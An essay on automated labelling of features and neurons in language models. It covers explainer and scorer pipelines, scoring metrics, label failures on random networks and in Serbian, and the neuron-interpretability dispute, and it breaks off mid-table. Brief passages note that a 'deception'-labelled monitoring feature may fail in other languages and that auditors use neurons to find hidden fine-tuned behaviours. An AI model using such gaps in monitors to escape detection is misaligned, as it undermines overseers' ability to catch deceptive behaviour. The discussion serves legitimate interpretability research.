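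The lack of a name also affected how Kendiukhov interpreted the features. In Geneformer's first layer, 1.8% of features were persistent, with close counterparts in 4 to 10 layers, and the rest were short-lived, appearing in three at most. Only 3.7% of the persistent features had an annotation, compared with 59.6% of the short-lived ones. Kendiukhov infers that the short-lived features carry the biological content. That may be true, but the annotation rate measures agreement with the five databases, so the same figures would result if the persistent features represented something that none of the databases describes.

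## How a language model labels features

Kendiukhov could annotate the features of cell models by comparing their genes with databases. No such database exists for the features of language models, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels. This model, the explainer, reads texts on which a feature is active and describes in a phrase what they have in common. A scorer, often a language model too, then uses the phrase to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

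In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers acknowledged in OpenAI's announcement that the vast majority scored poorly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to sparse autoencoders, whose features scored much better than neurons. They estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200, while testing the labels with one common method costs about $5,900, which gives researchers a reason to publish untested labels.

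### From activating texts to a label

Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record each feature's activity at every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The choice of text affects which features can get a label. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text to study an SAE with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%.

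Next, the researchers choose examples for the explainer. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues used the texts on which a neuron was most active because these led to better labels than random texts. But the strongest examples show only one end of a feature's range. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer was given the strongest examples and produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. When it was given examples from the whole range, its label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label was correct for 95% of marked tokens and 93% of texts, compared with 80% and 74% for the narrower one. The feature apparently responds partly to spelling, although the strongest examples had made it look like a concept.

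Wider sampling improved the scores on average, but it can hide a pattern. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers that was right 89% of the time in both tests, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that did little better than guessing.

Some pipelines from 2026 therefore mix the two kinds of example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range. By contrast, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, follow what they call the standard pipeline and give GPT-5 mini five activating examples, along with the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely in the model's output.

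The explainer's instructions can introduce expectations too. Paulo and colleagues tell it to keep the description short and not to list possible interpretations, and they let it leave out uninformative examples. It must end its reply with an interpretation. These instructions make labels readable, but they also hide the examples that didn't fit and any rival description. In the DAX and MED variant of Wason's task, people did better when they had a second hypothesis to test, but Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer not to offer one. Some pipelines are less restrictive. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) can generate several hypotheses for a feature and rank them. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), Tjuatja and Neubig first have the explainer decide whether the examples form a coherent group.

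Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, asks for labels of only a few words. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes how the site's newer labeling method corrected some earlier labels. One feature had the label "citation numbers", although in every example the token after the strongest activation was "8". The new method shows the explainer the tokens that come after the strongest activations, and the label became "say 8". Lin concedes that the method may do worse on subtle patterns across longer texts, though he had not yet found a case.

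Different explainers can give the same feature very different labels. Neuronpedia's page for the same method, *np_max-act-logits*, lists two labels for a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, both alongside a passage about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". These labels predict activity on quite different texts. For a feature in another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku both wrote "consciousness". Such agreement is more reassuring, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) caution in *DECODE* that explainers may agree because they share biases. Their system compares labels from three explainers and has people inspect a sample of the features.

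### The pull of likely words

An explainer writes by choosing likely words, so it tends to favour common concepts over rare ones. The strength of this tendency is normally unknown, but Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, built a similar preference into their method as an explicit term. They search for a one-token label by adjusting the weight pᵢ on each possible token i. The search minimises the sum of three terms. One measures how badly the label predicts the feature's activity, and another discourages spreading the weight over many tokens. The third is proportional to

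Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i in the label's place. If all the weight is on one token, this term equals −log q. A token with a probability of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a penalty of 9.2, before multiplication by a constant that the researchers choose. An unusual label can still win, but it has to predict the feature's activity better than a common one.

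This preference is useful when the model's concepts are also common among people. Patel and colleagues tested their labels on 100 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using only the labels and the question's context, GPT-5 mini sorted the active features into groups, and for 97 of the questions it found a group representing the unstated middle step (Texas, in this example). Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, so the model being studied does use the features grouped by these labels.

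On arithmetic, however, the group labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found. Patel and colleagues note that people draw on much more context than a few activating texts. Another possible reason is that the intermediate steps of a network's arithmetic lack the familiar names that states and countries have. OpenAI's announcement mentions an even harder case, in which a neuron represents a concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

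### Three ways to score a label

Three scores are common. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, defines all of them formally.

| Score | What the scorer receives with the label | What it predicts | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A text | The feature's activity at every token | 0 |
| Detection | Several texts | Whether the feature is active anywhere in each text | 0.5 |
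| Fuzzing | Texts with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | 0.5 |

The simulation score is the correlation between the true activity a and the predicted activity p, calculated over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose a feature's activity on five tokens is 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A label that leads the scorer to predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.97, although it misses the weaker activation completely. A label that catches only the weaker activation, with predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, scores 0. The simulation score therefore rewards labels that describe the strongest activations, even when the test texts contain weak ones.

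Detection and fuzzing treat weak and strong activations alike, so the score depends on which activations the researchers include. Chen scores both tests by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active examples that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive examples that it rejects. The two scores can differ. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but the label did little to help it predict which texts they would appear in.

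There is some evidence that the scores track label quality. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described the activating texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But Chen found that some pipelines construct their test examples in a way that lets a simple rule score well without using the label.

The scorer may also share the explainer's assumptions. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used Gemini Flash in both roles for most of their experiments, and Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and as one of their three explainers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour its own labels, but argue that this matters less when it classifies examples than when it judges quality. Their argument addresses a preference for familiar wording, but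 not associations that the explainer and scorer share. If one model describes numbered rules as "legal language", a similar model may classify numbered rules as legal language, and the label will score well even if a human reader would take it to mean something else.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and test the other's. This should reduce the problem, although models trained on similar text probably share many associations. The scorer's prompt can also make scoring more lenient. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), the prompt includes the advice "Try not to be overly specific in your interpretation of the explanation", which may let a vague label pass.

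Researchers sometimes also use the score to choose what to label. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues started from random directions in the model's activity, labelled each one, and then adjusted it to fit the scorer's predictions. After repeated rounds, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. This shows that directions with good labels exist, but the procedure would find them whether or not the model used them as units.

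Discarding features has a similar effect. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a detector of AI-written text. The detector ignores every feature whose simulation score is below a threshold, and it explains its verdicts by listing the labels of the features that contributed most. The threshold keeps the worst labels out of the explanations, but it also limits every explanation to features a language model could describe.

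### Numbered clauses labelled "legal language"

Suppose a feature responds to numbered clauses, such as "4.2 The tenant shall". In a collection of 100,000 short texts, it is active on 1,000. Of these, 300 are contracts and other legal texts, and 700 are technical standards, manuals, minutes and the rules of board games. The feature is inactive on another 1,700 legal texts, which have no numbered clauses. Its 100 strongest activations are all in contracts, so the explainer labels it "legal language".

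Suppose also that the scorer recognises legal texts perfectly and predicts that the feature is active on exactly those texts. Precision is the share of its predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that it predicts.

| Test texts | Correctly predicted active | Missed | Wrongly predicted active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strongest, 100 random inactive | 100 | 0 | 2 | 98% | 100% |
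| 100 random activating, 100 random inactive | 30 | 70 | 2 | 94% | 30% |
| 100 legal texts without numbered clauses | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined |

The label looks almost perfect when tested on the strongest examples. Testing it on random activating texts shows that it misses most of what the feature responds to, but its precision remains high because fewer than 2% of random inactive texts are legal. An analyst might conclude that the label is correct but incomplete, and change it to "legal language and technical documents". Only the legal texts without numbered clauses show that legal language alone does not activate the feature. In the whole collection, the label's precision is 15% (300 out of 2,000).

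A scorer that shares the explainer's associations would make the label look better. If the scorer also classified 200 of the 700 other texts as legal because their numbered rules look official, recall on random activating texts would rise from 30% to 50%, even though the feature and the label had not changed.

Schulz and Fallows found a similar problem with an artificial feature that was active only on mammals. Their method labelled it "animal", because the training data contained few non-mammal animals and the wrong label was rarely penalised. When they added more non-mammals, the label became "mamm", the beginning of "mammal".

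The researchers could add such examples because they already knew the right answer. For an unknown feature, somebody has to guess which inactive texts would be informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* automates the guess by including inactive texts on which a feature with a similar direction is active. If that feature responds to legal texts in general, these texts would expose the mistake in the example above. *From Input to Output* (2026) instead prompts the explainer for a hypothesis "with explicit exclusions". A label such as "numbered clauses, not legal language in general" would be easier to test, but an explainer that has read only contracts has no good basis for writing it.

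### Labels and motif matches compared

The pipeline has much in common with a motif search, but some of Tomtom's safeguards have no counterpart.

| | Motif search | Automated labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Possible names | The entries in a database | Any short phrase |
| If nothing fits | The nearest entry, with a poor E-value | Usually a familiar or vague phrase |
| Weak or odd cases | Averaging hides rare variants | The strongest examples leave out weak activations |
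| Allowance for chance | A P-value for every match | None for an individual label |
| Evidence behind the name | Experiments on a protein | The texts that the explainer read |

Both procedures tend to return the nearest familiar answer. The label "legal language", like the name of a well-known transcription factor given to a fragment of some other motif, describes part of the evidence but suggests a whole body of knowledge that may not apply. Both procedures also lose information before the naming starts. A second way of binding can disappear when TF-MoDISco averages seqlets, and a set of top examples can leave out a second meaning, as happened with "Buffy".

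An advantage of automated labelling is its open vocabulary. An explainer could write "say 8" without anyone first recording it in a database. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a model trained specifically to write labels, includes a label for a feature that responds to "Further," at the start of an additional point in academic writing. The disadvantage is that phrases have no fixed meaning, and a vague one can fit almost any example. Two analysts who report a match to the same JASPAR entry are referring to the same table of numbers, but two who report "science/tech" may expect the feature to respond to different texts.

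Tomtom's E-value corrects for the number of entries searched, but an explainer chooses from an unlimited number of phrases, so its search can't be corrected for in the same way. Scoring the label on new texts largely solves this part of the problem, because a phrase that fits the first texts by chance will usually fail on others.

Paulo and colleagues scored randomly assigned labels and found a median of 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing, compared with about 0.75 for the real labels, so the real labels usually contain information about their own features. But this comparison does not show how often an explainer would find a good label for a feature that plays no part in the model's computation, just as a small P-value does not show that a pattern is a binding site.

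A name from JASPAR, such as ZNF460, comes with a history of experiments that others can check. A Neuronpedia label comes with the name of the model that wrote it and an example of text that activates the feature, so a reader who doubts the label has to test the feature again. The experiments behind a JASPAR name can also mislead, because an artefact that matches ZNF460 seems to be supported by all the evidence for ZNF460. Readers are less likely to trust a Neuronpedia label too much, at least until someone uses it to explain a model's behaviour.

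### SAE-RNA and its list of known motifs

Kim and Nam (2026) combine the two practices in *SAE-RNA*. They trained sparse autoencoders on RiNALMo, a language model trained on RNA sequences, and had GPT-5 label the features. RNA folds back on itself, forming paired stretches called stems and unpaired ones such as the hairpin loops at their ends, so the examples GPT-5 received for each feature showed the structure at each position as well as the activating letters. GPT-5 also received summary statistics, such as the most common pairs and triplets of letters.

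The prompt also listed 34 known RNA motifs. If the activations matched one, GPT-5 was to "use its canonical name". Unlike a database search, the prompt allowed answers outside the list. GPT-5 was to note and describe any recurring novel motif, and to say so in its rationale if ambiguity was high. Many general labelling prompts lack these sensible precautions.

Kim and Nam then treat features that align with known motifs as "internal validation". This evidence is weaker because GPT-5 had seen the list of motifs, so some of the agreement may come from the prompt. Labelling the same features with and without the list would show how much. Kim and Nam also cross-check some labels against structural annotations, but GPT-5 had received annotations from the same dataset. The cross-check can therefore catch cases where GPT-5 misread its evidence, but it isn't independent evidence that a feature detects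 a structure.

The published tables contain a selection of 15 labels, none of which names a motif from the list or describes a novel one. All 15 describe a feature as "poly" or "rich" in certain letters, as in "Poly-G" and "U-rich", and most add a structure. The prompt gave "poly-A tracts" and "AU-rich runs" as examples of what to write when no known motif fitted. The labels may well be accurate, since simple features probably do respond to runs of one letter. But the examples in a prompt can act as a second, shorter list of expected answers. The request to acknowledge ambiguity may have had some effect, because two labels include the remark that no structure was dominant.

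The structural half of a label also needs a comparison with chance. One feature is labeled "Poly-U [S]", where S stands for stem, because about 50% of its activations were in stems. If half of all the letters in the dataset were in stems, a randomly active feature would have the same share. Another feature is labeled "GC-rich [S]", with about 75% of its activations in stems. G and C form strong pairs and are common in stems, so a feature that responded only to these letters could have this share without representing structure.

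Kim and Nam describe SAE-RNA as an exploratory framework, not a validated method of discovery. They write that without outside evidence it is difficult to tell whether a feature reflects a meaningful motif, a correlated sequence pattern or noise. They trained the autoencoders on only 10,000 sequences, and isolated activations in long sequences may be noise. The labels may also depend on the choice of layer, threshold and sparsity penalty, for which no standard exists. In preliminary tests with artificially altered motifs, the features' activity was too unstable to support reliable conclusions.

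## Tests of automated labels

A label predicts when a feature is active. It can be wrong because the feature is inactive on texts that fit the label or active on texts that don't. A label can also describe the activity correctly, but the model may not use the feature in the way the label suggests. Huang and colleagues tested labels for all three faults in 2023. Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported in 2021 that one neuron could seem to mean different things on different datasets. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count this among the observations that led researchers to turn from neurons to learned features such as those of SAEs. Newer experiments test whether labels can score well even when the network is untrained, and whether published labels hold for texts unlike the ones used to produce them.

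### Labels for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) labelled the features of language models that had learned nothing. They compared five versions of models from Pythia, a family ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In this table, an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the model.

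| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers replace all weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but the trained embeddings stay |
| Initial | The weights are those the model had before training |
| Control | The weights are the trained ones, but each token gets fresh random noise as its embedding every time it occurs |

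For each version, they trained SAEs on the activity of the model's layers and picked 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and was also the scorer in the fuzzing test, where it judged whether marked tokens fitted a label. The score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

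In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear gap between trained and random versions. So the score seems to separate trained networks from random ones less well as models grow.

A random network can do this well because it still treats each token consistently. Suppose the activity x entering a layer is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W, even a random one, gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries of z are nonzero, but their directions are now columns of WD, which an SAE can also search for. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may make their input even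 sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more.

Features found in a random network mostly reflect the identity of the token. Heap and colleagues measured this by taking each feature's strongest examples and calculating the entropy of its activity over tokens, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the activity. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and did not show the same rise.

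The labels of the random features may therefore be accurate. If a feature responds only to the word "river", "the word river" is the right label and deserves its score, but it isn't evidence of anything the model has learned. Paulo and colleagues' comparison with randomly assigned labels can't detect this problem, because it tests only whether the labels fit the features. Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. They object that the average score doesn't show any such difference.

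### Published labels in other languages

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels that people already use, those on Neuronpedia for Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. The test uses Serbian because its speakers write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other letter by letter without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same language, wording and meaning.

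Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each was paired with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and recorded which features were active at the last token.

The features themselves carried a good deal of meaning across languages. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no script, language or wording, yet the features active on both made up 39% of those active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The overlap was 73% for the same Serbian sentence written in its two alphabets.

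To test the labels, Karne kept features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose label described a topic or meaning, for example "Olympic athletes". Such a label predicts that the feature will also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The table gives the share of cases in which it was not. (The paper calls these cases misses, because the feature misses the sentence. In the example of the numbered clauses, they would count as wrongly predicted activations.)

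| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the labels failed about four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. Meaning can't explain the gap between scripts. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model has seen most. In recent crawls, English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages, Russian of 6–7%, and Serbian of about 0.2%. Latin is the more common of the two scripts used for Serbian.

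The fourfold gap is probably too large, as Karne acknowledges. Every selected feature had to be active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which favours other English and Russian versions of the same sentence. This requirement favours neither Serbian alphabet, so the comparison between the two is less biased. A feature that was inactive at the last token may also have been active earlier in the sentence, and a related, more general feature may have taken its place.

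The labels were reasonably good by the usual standard. A manual check of some failures found them largely accurate for the feature's own strongest examples, and labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results. Two explainers can therefore agree and still both omit a limitation that doesn't appear in the examples they read. This matters most when someone uses a label such as "deception" to choose a feature for monitoring a model, because the monitor may work less well in Serbian, and neither the label nor a test in English would show that.

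### Existing labels as the answer key

Researchers run a further risk when they treat existing labels as correct and grade new ones by how well they agree with them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce a feature's label from its direction, without reading any example texts. They used Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B as training data and tested the models on 1,550 features held back from training.

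Each new label received two scores, both multiplied by 100 here. For the first, a language model judged how closely the label agreed with Neuronpedia's. The model's judgments agreed with people's 81% of the time. The second was a simulation score, calculated using a separate model as the simulator.

| Source of the label | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia itself | 100 | 43.3 |
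| Llama 3.1 8B after training (the version with the best simulation score) | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Label of the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five settings | 40.1 | 36.4 |

The original labels, which serve as the right answers in the first column, predict activity with a correlation of only 0.43. The model trained on these labels did slightly better, probably because careless mistakes follow no pattern, so a model that learns from tens of thousands of labels picks up what they have in common rather than the individual mistakes. But when the model corrects a mistake, its score in the first column falls. For example, if Neuronpedia's old label "citation numbers" were the answer key, the correction "say 8" would score poorly.

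In the last two rows, copying the label of a similar feature scores 18 points higher on agreement than asking the untrained model, but almost 3 points lower on prediction. The untrained model's scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of five settings. Even so, a researcher who looked only at agreement would pick the method that predicts worse, because its labels resemble the ones already in use. The simulator isn't neutral either, since Li and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia labels too.

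Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, score descriptions without needing a correct answer to compare them with. One model describes a whole activation (all the activity at one token, not a single feature) in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description scores higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Descriptions can still contain invented details, because a false detail may barely affect the reconstruction if the rest of the text carries the necessary information. Karne adds that these descriptions, like ordinary labels, may be accurate for the inputs they came from and fail on others.

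### The dispute over neurons with one meaning

All these results concern labels for features, which researchers adopted because naming single neurons seemed hopeless. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata on 15 October 2026, argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata had started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Using newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

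Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about another 7% have two related ones. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and his essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as evidence that networks represent unrelated things with one neuron. Cammarata looked at the images again for a single shared feature and saw a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The Hindustan Times article calls the category "pointy objects" and reports that pool tables also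 activate the neuron, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

The rise from 1.7% to 70% can't come from the model, which hasn't changed, or from sampling error, since the margin with 500 neurons is about 4 percentage points. Better tools probably account for part of it, but the two figures also measure different things. The 2023 figure depended on how well the labels predicted activity, whereas the new one counts neurons judged to have one main meaning, based on how the activating texts belong together. A neuron can have one main meaning even when its activity is hard to predict from a short label.

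Counting poles rather than neurons also improves the result for Qwen3-32B. A neuron that is positive on French text and negative on dates responds to two unrelated things, but each of its poles responds to only one. If 10% of poles fall short, up to 20% of neurons could have at least one pole that does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who considers the essay good work that some readers have oversold, also points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

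Cammarata acknowledges that the number can change a good deal depending on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. He doesn't think this matters much and cares more about why things share a neuron.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and still sees several unrelated meanings in some of its examples. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors on the 2023 tests, regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center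 writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

### Better explanations or looser ones

A broader label can be better because it captures what the examples have in common, or worse because it fits almost anything. The share of activations that fit the label does not distinguish these cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cat-and-car neuron is active on 1% of images. The label "cat faces or car fronts" fits 1.5% of all images and 70% of the active ones, while "pointy objects" fits 20% of all images and 100% of the active ones.

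| Label | Active images that fit it | Fitting images that are active |
|---|---|---|
| Cat faces or car fronts | 70% | 47% |
| Pointy objects | 100% | 5% |

An analyst who looks only at images that activate the neuron sees the first column and prefers the broad label. The second column shows that this label also covers objects that don't activate the neuron. Because the label is too broad, the analyst can reveal the error with a positive test, by showing the neuron a random selection of pointy objects and counting how many activate it.

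The dobermann and the flames help distinguish between possible labels for the neuron. A label about animal faces would wrongly include the dobermann, and a list of cats and cars would leave out the flames. These examples are stronger evidence if someone predicted the neuron's responses before seeing them, because a person who already knows the responses can easily decide that a pool table is pointy and a dobermann is not.

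Some of Cammarata's other examples are more convincing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. This was a test because the decoding could easily have produced something else. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often detects that the word "boat" comes next. His tool had analysed only the preceding text, the same limitation that Lin's labelling method corrected with "say 8".

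Shone and Dunlap found a similar neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. It is active on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The neuron's automated label describes what activates it and does not mention John. A label saying that the neuron adds "John" covers both cases, is narrower than a list of topics, and is easy to refute. The neurons they studied contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. However, a neuron could pass this test by doing one job in some texts and a different one in others.

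Recursive generalization, Cammarata's name for the way a neuron's meaning branches out during training, is harder to capture in a label. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The history explains why these belong together, but nobody would predict "do it yourself" from "iy" alone, and "iy" could have branched in many other directions. A label for this neuron has to list the branches. So whether the neuron has one meaning depends on the purpose. A shared origin may be enough for understanding how networks learn, but predicting when the neuron will be active requires a complete list.

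Nanda also worries about completeness. In the Hindustan Times article, he doubts that anyone can guarantee a full account of what a neuron does, and suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of something dangerous when it is active together with, say, a neuron for socks. A full account is harder to give for larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest does (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. The study did not test labels, but anyone explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron would have to explain far more neurons in the larger model.

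*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are SAE-like models that use sparse features to imitate a layer of neurons. In late layers, a substantial fraction of the active features closely matched single neurons, which the features were supposed to replace. The other features varied more between training runs. A label for one of these may therefore describe something that another run would not produce, while a label for a neuron at least refers to a part of the model.

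Cammarata's colleagues followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, as in the example of the numbered clauses. If a neuron were active on one passage in 100 and the judge misclassified 5% of both active and inactive passages, then in 10,000 passages it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick out 495 others. Only 16% of its picks would be right.

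In a more demanding causal test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back the activity that a simulator predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which a label that merely sounded right would not do. They also conclude that some neurons have several meanings and that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker.

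A blind test could settle much of the argument about looseness. One analyst would study half of a neuron's activating examples and, before seeing anything else, write down two labels, the best unifying phrase (such as "V shapes") and the best plain list (such as "cat faces or car fronts"). A second person, without access to the neuron's activity, would collect new examples on which the labels disagree, such as V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and cats and cars seen from angles that show no V. A scorer would use each label to predict the neuron's response to these examples before anyone ran the model on them.

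If the unifying phrase predicts these cases better than the list does, it is the better explanation, however broad it sounds. If the list predicts them better, the phrase was too loose. The analyst should also receive some random directions without knowing which they are, because someone determined to find a single meaning may find one in those too. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline for their analysis. For a language model, the new examples should also come from other languages and kinds of text, given what Karne found.

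The test would work just as well on narrow labels. In another passage Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking the righteous feeling people get when something cheap outperforms a more expensive rival. This label is specific, but it might be just a plausible story based on a handful of examples. Texts that contain only the bargain or only the righteousness would show which parts of the description matter.

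The test would not resolve Nanda's worry about completeness, since no set of examples covers every input a model may receive. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that part of the original motivation for this research was to anticipate problematic behaviour before it appears in use. The inputs that matter most for that purpose may be unlike any used to test the labels.

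### What labels do well

Many labels are still accurate enough to be useful. In Karne's deepest tested layer, content features responded to a reworded English sentence about 93% of the time and to a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic, the worst case, about 65% of the time. Without a label, a researcher has no reason to try a feature on a sentence about Olympic athletes.

Labels can also guide experiments. Using only a neuron's description, the models in Tigges and colleagues' study wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a positive test, so a label that was too narrow could pass it. But a label unrelated to the neuron is very unlikely to have led to such texts.

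In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on their automated descriptions, the passages that activate them most and what they add to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

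Auditors also used neurons to find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) had put into a model. A wrong label does little harm here, because the auditor uses it to decide which of several hundred thousand neurons to look at first, then changes the neuron's activity and watches what the model does.

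## A labelling procedure with controls

A researcher who publishes a label as a finding needs stronger evidence than an auditor who uses it only to decide where to look. The errors described so far suggest eight steps, which work for both motif searches and automated labels.

| Step | Error it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the pattern before looking up names | Noticing only the details that fit a name | A few minutes per pattern |
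| 2. Fix the database or prompt, and the threshold | Adjusting the search until an expected name appears | Separate data for trial and error |
| 3. Add known artefacts to the possible answers | Naming an artefact after the nearest transcription factor or concept | Compiling the list |
| 4. Allow "no label" | Reporting the nearest answer when none fits | Some real patterns stay unnamed |
| 5. Run decoys | Mistaking a procedure that labels everything for a successful one | Up to twice as much labelling |
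| 6. Test the label on cases chosen to break it | Labels that are too broad or too narrow | Somebody has to think of the cases |
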